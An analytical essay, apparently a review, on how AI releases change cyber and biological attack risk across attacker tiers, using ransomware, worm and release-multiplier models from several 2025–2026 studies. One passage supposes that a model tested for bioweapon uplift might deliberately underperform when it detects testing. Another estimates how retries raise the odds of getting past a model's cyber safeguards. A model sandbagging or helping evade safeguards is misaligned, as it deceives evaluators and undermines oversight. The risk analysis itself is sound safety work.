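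The figure for past successes also mixes individuals with groups. LockBit had about 2,500 victims over four years, or about three a year for each affiliate. The researchers treated similar figures as successes per person and multiplied by ten to get the total for a group. If an affiliate is already a group of ten, as in their count of actors, the estimate falls from 350 attempts to 35. Two convicted LockBit affiliates each carried out at least four to six successful attacks a year, which supports the higher figure, but the people prosecutors catch may be unusually active.

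Ten groups making 200 attempts each a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage per success, would cause about $102 million in damage a year, including about $21 million in ransom. As a check, the researchers scaled the ransom up to all 3,000 people and got about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis recorded for 2024. The match supports the estimated ransom per person but not the separate factors behind it, since half as many attempts with twice the chance of success would give the same total. It also doesn't test the count of 10 groups, which cancels out in the scaling. A developer needs the separate factors because a release might bring in new groups without changing how often the existing ones attack.

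GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* estimates the total damage from cybercrime as a baseline for judging AI's effect. Such a total could show a large rise in harm, but not which tier of attackers caused it.

### Nine experts and two rounds

To estimate the effect of AI on the ransomware scenario, SaferAI invited 43 cyber security experts, nine of whom took part. The researchers described an AI model by the hardest task it could solve on a standard test, and chose five levels of difficulty. For each level, each expert estimated ten factors, including the number of groups, the attempts per group and the chance of passing each step, which made 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range.

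The experts first made their estimates alone. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and estimated again.

They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the AI model's assumed ability rose, the spread of their estimates widened for quantities but not for probabilities. This is partly because a 60% chance of getting into a network can rise only to 100%, while the number of groups has no upper limit.

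Experts at the workshop also disagreed about what keeps people out of ransomware. Some thought technical skill was not the main barrier. LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they recognise the group's name. Others expected newcomers to work without a service, using old ransomware code that is already public. The experts were divided on whether AI would lead groups to attempt more attacks. Some expected it to take over the slowest technical work, while others doubted that groups would want the attention that many more attacks would bring. A test of a model's hacking ability cannot settle either question.

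Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average did not consistently give wider ranges, so a narrow range was not a reliable sign that an expert was right.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI used estimates from a language model playing five kinds of security specialist. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the model's.

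The simulated experts' estimates showed the largest effect of current AI in the OC1 fraud scenario, but no consistent pattern across the tiers. For OC5 espionage, they estimated that current AI would reduce the harm, because the tools might mislead or slow down skilled operators. SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions. The comparison between tiers needs particular caution because it relies on simulated estimates of the quantities on which the model and the human experts differed most.

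### Hidden attackers and double counting

Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they notice. Estimates therefore depend heavily on what each source counts as an attempt. One source that SaferAI cites recorded 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 ransomware affiliates. That source presumably included every automated scan or email. SaferAI counted an attempt only when a group tried to exploit a flaw in a system it had already chosen.

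The number of groups can change even when the number of criminals does not. After police disrupted LockBit, the number of ransomware groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68. Some of these groups may consist of former LockBit affiliates working under new names, so the rise does not show that more people had taken up ransomware.

Double counting is also possible between tiers. One of SaferAI's OC2 scenarios is about brokers who steal login details and sell them to ransomware groups. Most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the details. Including that harm in both the broker's total and the buyer's would overstate the overall figure. A hacker group that runs both OC2 and OC3 operations could also be counted as two attackers, one in each tier.

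State operations are the hardest to count because the most capable attackers are the best at staying hidden. A standard way to estimate a hidden population is to compare two lists. Suppose one security company detects 40 operations, another detects 30, and 12 appear on both lists. If the companies detect operations independently, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100, including 42 that neither company detected. This method corrects for operations missed by chance, but not for those that every company misses for the same reason. If a state runs another 100 operations that neither company could detect, the estimate is still 100.

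### What terrorism databases record

Counts of biological attacks usually start from the Global Terrorism Database, which the research centre START at the University of Maryland compiles from news reports and other public sources. It covers more than 200,000 terrorist attacks of all kinds since 1970. In a 2022 analysis, Derrick Tin and colleagues found 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which caused nine deaths and 806 injuries. The Rajneeshee poisonings of 1984 account for most of the injuries.

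The database includes failed attacks but excludes plots that no one tried to carry out. It also excludes attacks by states. The original records for 1993, the year of Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attempts, went missing in an office move, and START could only partly reconstruct them.

START also has a database of incidents in which non-state actors used or pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It starts in 1990 and includes plots and attempts to acquire material as well as attacks, so it is better for estimating how many people try. It covers only people with ideological motives, so it excludes ordinary criminals, such as someone who poisons a relative for money. Neither database can include a plot that nobody discovered or that the police have kept secret.

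The two databases would give different success rates for the same history, because counting abandoned plots increases the number of attempts but not the number of successes. An analyst has to use the same definition of an attempt for both the number of attempts and the chance of success. Taking the number of plots from one database and the success rate of actual attacks from the other would overstate the harm.

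### What a record of no successes allows

The 33 recorded biological attacks killed nine people in 50 years, so none of them killed 100. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. We can calculate that bound if we assume such attacks happen independently at a constant average rate, because the chance of seeing none is then e^(−rate × years), where e is about 2.718.

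| True average rate | Chance of none in 50 years |
|---|---|
| One every 1,000 years | 95% |
| One every 100 years | 61% |
| One every 50 years | 37% |
| One every 17 years | 5% |
| One every 10 years | 0.7% |

By the usual convention, an analyst would reject only attack rates that would give the record less than a 5% chance of occurring. That rules out rates above about one attack every 17 years but leaves every lower rate, including zero. If an attack killed 100,000 people on average, the expected toll could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 6,000 deaths a year.

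The same reasoning applies to the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With no successes in 33 attempts, that chance could be as high as about 9%. If there were another 300 failed attempts that nobody noticed, the limit would fall to 0.9%, but those hidden failures would also mean that more people were trying. The 33 attempts also differed in their aims, and many were probably never meant to kill 100 people.

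A period without attacks after a release would be equally hard to interpret. If a model raised the attack rate tenfold, from one every 1,000 years to one every 100, the chance of five years without an attack would fall only from 99.5% to 95%.

### Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps

There have been few attacks, so some researchers use theoretical models to estimate which tier a future attacker would come from. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson built one in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) to study whether many weak actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk.

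One model assumes that actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors are common and powerful ones are much rarer. In the model, an actor must pass N steps to cause a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest actors to close to one for the most powerful. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of passing all of them is the chance of passing one step, raised to the Nth power.

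In this invented example, the number of attackers falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in power, and each attacker tries once. The table shows the average number of successes.

| Steps | 1,000 weak attackers, 10% per step | 100 medium attackers, 50% per step | 10 powerful attackers, 90% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 8.1 |
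| 1 | 100 | 50 | 9 |

When an attack takes five steps, the likely perpetrator is a powerful attacker, even though weak attackers are 100 times as numerous. When it takes two or three steps, the likely perpetrator is a medium attacker, and when it takes one, a weak attacker. Going from five steps to one increases powerful attackers' successes by about half and weak attackers' successes 10,000-fold. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern in their full model. An AI model that made some steps trivial for everyone who downloaded it could therefore change the likely perpetrator without changing anyone's motives.

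The number of attackers who try also matters. If fear of retaliation led only one in 100 powerful attackers to try, their average at five steps would fall from 5.9 successes to 0.06. The perpetrator would then probably be a medium attacker.

### Unequal and linked steps

Real attacks rarely consist of equally hard steps. Suppose that all attackers pass four of the five steps 90% of the time and pass the fifth at the rates in the table. The weak attackers would then average 66 successes, the medium attackers 33 and the powerful ones 5.9. The tiers rank in the same order as for a one-step attack. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that when steps vary in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on actors.

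The effect therefore depends greatly on which step a model removes. Removing one of the easy steps would raise the weak attackers' average from 66 to 73, while removing the hard one would raise it to 656. An evaluation that counted the steps a model helps with could miss this difference.

Independence is just as doubtful, because someone who is good at one step is often good at the next. A tier's average can hide such exceptional people, just as a trial's average can. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 weak attackers are as able as the powerful ones. The weak tier's average chance at each step would rise only from 10% to 10.8%, but those ten people would together average 5.9 successes in the original five-step attack, compared with 0.01 for the whole tier without them.

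The example also gives each attacker one try per step. With ten independent tries per step, a weak attacker's chance of passing each step rises from 10% to 65%, and an average of 117 of the 1,000 weak attackers would pass all five. Attackers can't always try again, since a failure may use up scarce material or alert the police. A model that helped them find out why a try had failed, using few resources, would give them more useful tries without making any single try more likely to work.

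### When a release changes who tries

All these counts start from current attackers, but a release may attract new ones. SaferAI acknowledges that its method has trouble with attacks that nobody in a tier attempts yet, such as unskilled hackers targeting a uranium plant's control systems. The baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero, so the analyst has to estimate the new number directly.

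The history of computer worms, programs that spread between machines by themselves, suggests that many potential attackers may be inactive. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, some of which infected tens of millions of systems. Security then improved, and states carried out the recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti infer that many people would try again if AI made it easier. But today's hackers may have other interests, and ransomware now offers them a way to make money that few hackers had then.

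Publication has led to new attacks before. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. The case shows how quickly capable attackers can use published tools, but it is weak evidence that amateurs would do the same.

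Halstead and Righetti estimate capability and willingness separately, which avoids the problem of multiplying zero. They consider a future model that would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the kind of tool such a worm needs. If there were 1,000 of these hackers, 250 would become capable. If 1% of those 250 were willing to release a worm, there would be 2.5 new attackers on average, and if 0.1% were willing, there would be 0.25. In their small survey of security experts and forecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round, respondents broadly agreed on the overall size of the risk but disagreed widely about the capability of mid-tier attackers and the willingness of states.

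Evidence from an actual AI release is sparse. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, although Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) note in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that one might have expected many more attacks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The centre counts complaints, so it would miss messages that fooled nobody and victims who never reported a loss. Phishing was also cheap and easy before ChatGPT, so few would-be fraudsters probably needed help with it. A model that supplied a skill people lacked might bring in many more new attackers.

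## A 2026 model of harm by attacker tier and type of release

The harm from publishing a model's weights depends on who can get the model as well as on the number of attackers in each tier, so a developer needs to consider both when deciding whether to publish. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine attacker tiers and types of release in one calculation for cyberattacks. They wanted to express developers' safety thresholds in a common unit, expected harm in dollars per year, so that outsiders could compare them. They present the numbers as illustrations of a method and warn against using them for release decisions without independent checks.

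### Tiers for attacks on third parties

The five attacker tiers, AT1 to AT5, follow the structure of RAND's OC1 to OC5. RAND graded operations to steal weights from an AI developer, whereas Anterola and colleagues grade attackers who use AI tools against other victims, such as a bank or a hospital. They changed the assumed resources and attacks to fit, and they warn readers not to treat an AT tier as equivalent to the OC level with the same number.

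RAND set limits on staff, time and money for each level, whereas the AT tiers are defined mainly by the attacks assigned to them. These assignments are not fully consistent. The paper puts ransomware against smaller companies in AT3 when matching its tiers to SaferAI's scenarios, but in AT2 when adding up the harm. Counting these attacks in AT3 in both places would raise the harm that AI adds in that tier from $18 billion to about $26 billion a year.

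### From attempts to dollars

The calculation has three steps:

1. Harm from one kind of attack = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success
2. Harm added by AI = harm with AI − harm without AI, summed over all kinds of attack
3. Added harm under a type of release = release multiplier × added harm under public hosted access

The first step combines the number of attackers with the number of attempts each one makes, so it cannot distinguish an increase in attackers from an increase in attempts per attacker.

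The multiplier is 1 for public hosted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because attackers can modify the model freely. In principle, each multiplier is the product of four factors: how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, and how often they escape detection. An allowance for leaks is then added.

Anterola and colleagues base their figure for the harm without AI on GovAI's estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. GovAI reviewed 27 earlier estimates and drew on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and global spending on cyber security. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. GovAI's figure excludes stolen intellectual property, so it omits much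 of the harm from state espionage.

They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add. The table groups the results by attacker tier.

| Tier | Attacks assigned to it | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI with public hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Password phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
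| AT2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against smaller companies | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| AT4 | Attacks on well-defended organisations and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| AT5 | Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole countries | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

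### AT3 under two types of release

AT3 contains two kinds of attack. For ransomware and network takeovers at large companies, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and that AI adds 10%, or 5,000 attempts. If 60% of those succeed and each success costs $4 million, the 3,000 successes do $12 billion of harm. For data theft and extortion, AI adds 2,500 attempts to the existing 25,000. At the same success rate and cost, the added attempts do $6 billion of harm, which brings the tier's total to $18 billion under public hosted access.

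With open weights, the multiplier is 2, so the added harm is $36 billion. Under trusted access, where the developer serves only users it has vetted, the multiplier for AT3 is 0.009 and the added harm is about $160 million. For the same model and the same tier, open weights therefore add more than 200 times as much harm as trusted access.

The next table gives all the multipliers and the resulting totals.

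| Type of release | AT1 | AT2 | AT3 | AT4 | AT5 | Total added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public hosted access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Hosted access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

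Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what public hosted access allows ($1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion). This target depends on the assumed harm without AI. It would be about 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion. The estimated harm from open weights and from public hosted access exceeds $1 billion at both ends of that range.

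These totals compare a world with the model to a world without AI, so they are not marginal risks in NTIA's sense.

### How much the answer depends on guesses

The multipliers are the authors' own priors, unsupported by measurements or citations. Checking them would take data on how often false identities pass vetting, how often users' prompts get past a model's safeguards, and how often accounts or weights are stolen. The trusted-access total of $0.32 billion depends heavily on these guesses. It assumes that vetting and monitoring cut AT1's exposure to 0.1% of the public level. If they cut it only to 3%, the total would exceed $1 billion.

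Another weakness is that the multiplier for open weights is 2 for every tier, although amateurs and leading states are unlikely to gain equally from having the weights. Using the same multiplier assumes away most of the question of which tier gains from publication. If the multiplier were instead 1 for AT1, 1.5 for AT2 and 3 for AT3, the total would fall only from $136 billion to $116 billion, but AT3's share would rise from 27% to 47%.

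Anterola and colleagues also chose the attempts, success rates and costs to add up to $500 billion, and they acknowledge that the large share of AT1 and AT2 is a modelling choice. Some of the results look wrong. Without AI, the figures imply six successful attacks on critical infrastructure a year at $3 billion each, plus slightly more than one national-scale attack a year at $10 billion. That would be more than one attack on the scale of NotPetya every year, yet Halstead and Righetti consider NotPetya and WannaCry plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

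Other choices push the total in both directions:

- The calculation counts only the extra attempts that AI brings. In the top three rows of the first table, AI-assisted attempts succeed more often than ordinary ones, but existing attackers get no such improvement. Giving them the same success rates would raise the total under public access from $68 billion to about $164 billion.
- The 60% success rate in AT3 comes from a simulated network that Mythos Preview took over in six of ten runs. Multiplying SaferAI's estimates for the separate steps of a ransomware attack gives 8.4%. The authors call the sevenfold gap an open question. Using the lower figure would cut AT3's added harm from $18 billion to $2.5 billion.
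- Defenders get no benefit from AI. If better defence cancelled half of the added harm in AT1 and AT2, where automated defence is probably most mature, the total would fall to $43 billion. If it cancelled all of it, about $18 billion would remain.

The dollar total also barely depends on how capable the model is. The total is still $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, because the figures for phishing, fraud and common malware aren't tied to any test. By this measure, the harm from public access to a much weaker model would be about fifty times the benchmark.

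The paper therefore justifies its proposed threshold separately. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six, in spring 2026 tests, but only OpenAI had a cyber threshold in its policy. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter. With the type of interval the paper uses, however, a single success is enough. Kimi K3's one full success in the British and American government tests would therefore have met the threshold if those tests used the required budget.

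### A year's total and a single incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total, and nearly three quarters of it comes from AT1 and AT2 attacks that each cause between $10,000 and $550,000 in damage. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each would total $1 billion, but none of them would meet the legal definition. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a reference point for size.

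In the model, only the two kinds of attack in AT5 have an average cost above $1 billion. With public hosted access, AI adds 0.0026 successful attacks of these kinds a year, or one every 380 years. With open weights, it adds one every 190 years. These figures understate the risk of a billion-dollar incident, because some attacks in lower tiers would cost far more than their average. Even so, the calculation that puts public hosted access at 68 times the benchmark also implies that a billion-dollar incident caused by AI would be very rare.

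### Newer capability results

The paper appeared in July 2026, when Mythos Preview had the best published result on The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a much harder network, in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. An OC1 attacker's budget is 20 times that cost.

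The tests had no active defenders, the models' cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the results led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Putting these results into the calculation raises AT3's success rate from 60% to 100%, which adds only $12 billion, for a total of about $80 billion under public access and $160 billion with open weights. Because the rate cannot exceed 100%, future models could raise this part of the estimate only through more attempts or costlier ones. Anterola and colleagues warn that attacks running at machine speed could make the number of attempts depend on the AI rather than on the number of attackers.

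The AT4 estimate may need a proportionally larger revision. The paper assumes that only 1% of AI-assisted attempts against well-defended organisations succeed. If newcomers with a model like Astra did as well as the paper's existing AT4 attackers, the tier's added harm would rise from $0.24 billion to $3 billion. It is unclear whether they could. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

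The attempt to set common thresholds has also fallen behind. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* reports that OpenAI now places Astra at its Critical level for cyber security. Anterola and colleagues could not propose a shared threshold at that level, because neither Google nor Anthropic had an equivalent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Attackers can try again, so their overall chance of getting past Astra's safeguards is higher than the 8.5% for a single request. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would get through at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI also monitors accounts, which should make repeated attempts riskier for the attacker.

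### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues set up the same calculation for biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars and four attacker tiers: novices with basic scientific training, people with roughly a master's degree, expert teams with a laboratory, and state programmes. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of passing each. They don't calculate a result because they have no defensible values to put in.

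One reason is that experts can estimate each stage of a sophisticated biological attack, but nobody can check the estimates against events. Such attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often attackers complete every stage, and the casualties are hypothetical.

A useful indicator would cover the whole attack, leave room for better models to score higher, and give results that several organisations had confirmed, but no available test does all three. Models already score near the maximum on written questions about planning. On a test of practical virology knowledge they score about 52%, against 22% for experts, but that test covers only part of the work. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole attack. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high,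 just under the factor of two that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 was then slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without error ranges, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance. A model that detected that it was being tested might also have deliberately underperformed.

Because the hardest stages limit the overall chance of success, the paper proposes setting a threshold on uplift at those stages, but estimates for them are missing. It also cautions that multiplying a single chance for each stage may understate the risk, since some stages can be completed in more than one way. Automation is also weakening the physical barriers, the paper warns.

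The paper seems right not to give a number for biology. But the contrast with cyber security is smaller than the paper suggests, because its release multipliers for cyberattacks are no better supported by evidence than a guess about biology would be.

### GovAI's estimate for one kind of attack

Halstead and Righetti of GovAI also estimated the damage in their worm scenario, in which AI gives a quarter of moderately skilled hackers the ability to develop an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software without any action by the victim. Their tiers, TA1 to TA5, use RAND's levels directly and sort attackers by the most demanding operation they can carry out. The table shows their estimates for an actor with a year to work, assuming no further progress in AI.

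| Tier | Number of actors | Chance of developing an elite exploit | Chance of completing the rest of the worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | About 1 million | About 0% | 1% |
| TA2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1% | 8% |
| TA3 | 100 to 1,000 | 6% | 33% |
| TA4 | 10 to 50 | 33% | About 100% |
| TA5 | About 5 | 95% | About 100% |

For TA3's chance of developing an elite exploit, the median cyber security expert in their survey said 1% and the median superforecaster 25%.

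If the two chances are independent, fewer than one in 10,000 TA2 hackers could now build such a worm alone. If AI raises the first chance to 25%, about 200 in 10,000 could.

For each tier, Halstead and Righetti multiply capability, willingness and damage, then combine the tiers into the chance of at least one attack. If the weights are open and have no safeguards, the elite ability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. When asked directly for the overall risk, the median expert put the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% with the new ability, about 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster said 15%, a threefold rise.

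Respondents gave higher estimates of total yearly damage. The median expert's estimate rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. The authors find the starting figures implausible, since past worms suggest about $1 billion a year, and give more weight to the other methods.

These results are far more alarming about single disasters than the AT5 figures above. The two studies differ mainly in how they treat tiers. Anterola and colleagues fix the harm per success for each kind of attack, so AI can help an AT2 attacker attack or succeed more often, but can't make each success as harmful as a state's. GovAI's scenario lets a lone professional hacker cause damage that previously only a state could cause. It also starts by assuming that the dangerous ability exists, while Anterola and colleagues try to estimate what a particular model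 adds. A calculation for a release decision would need to allow attackers to move between tiers in this way.

The studies also differ on safeguards. In the table of multipliers, safety filters reduce exposure more for AT5 than for AT1. GovAI's respondents thought that refusals and hosted access would mainly hinder the two lowest tiers, because stronger attackers could get past them or steal the weights. Their view is more plausible, and it fits the trusted-access multipliers, which rise with the tier.

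GovAI also asked about giving selected defenders a four-month head start before publishing the weights. The median respondent in each group expected this to lower the risk compared with publishing immediately, but several respondents doubted that four months was enough. Halstead and Righetti expect the greatest danger in the first two weeks to three months after a release, while users are still installing fixes. Defenders might begin to benefit on balance after 6 to 12 months, as software checked with AI replaces older versions.

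The median expert expected the elite ability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Mythos Preview, and the paper now finds it hard to rule out that an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would already have that ability. The paper's estimate also leaves out worms that adapt after release. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* describes a laboratory prototype.
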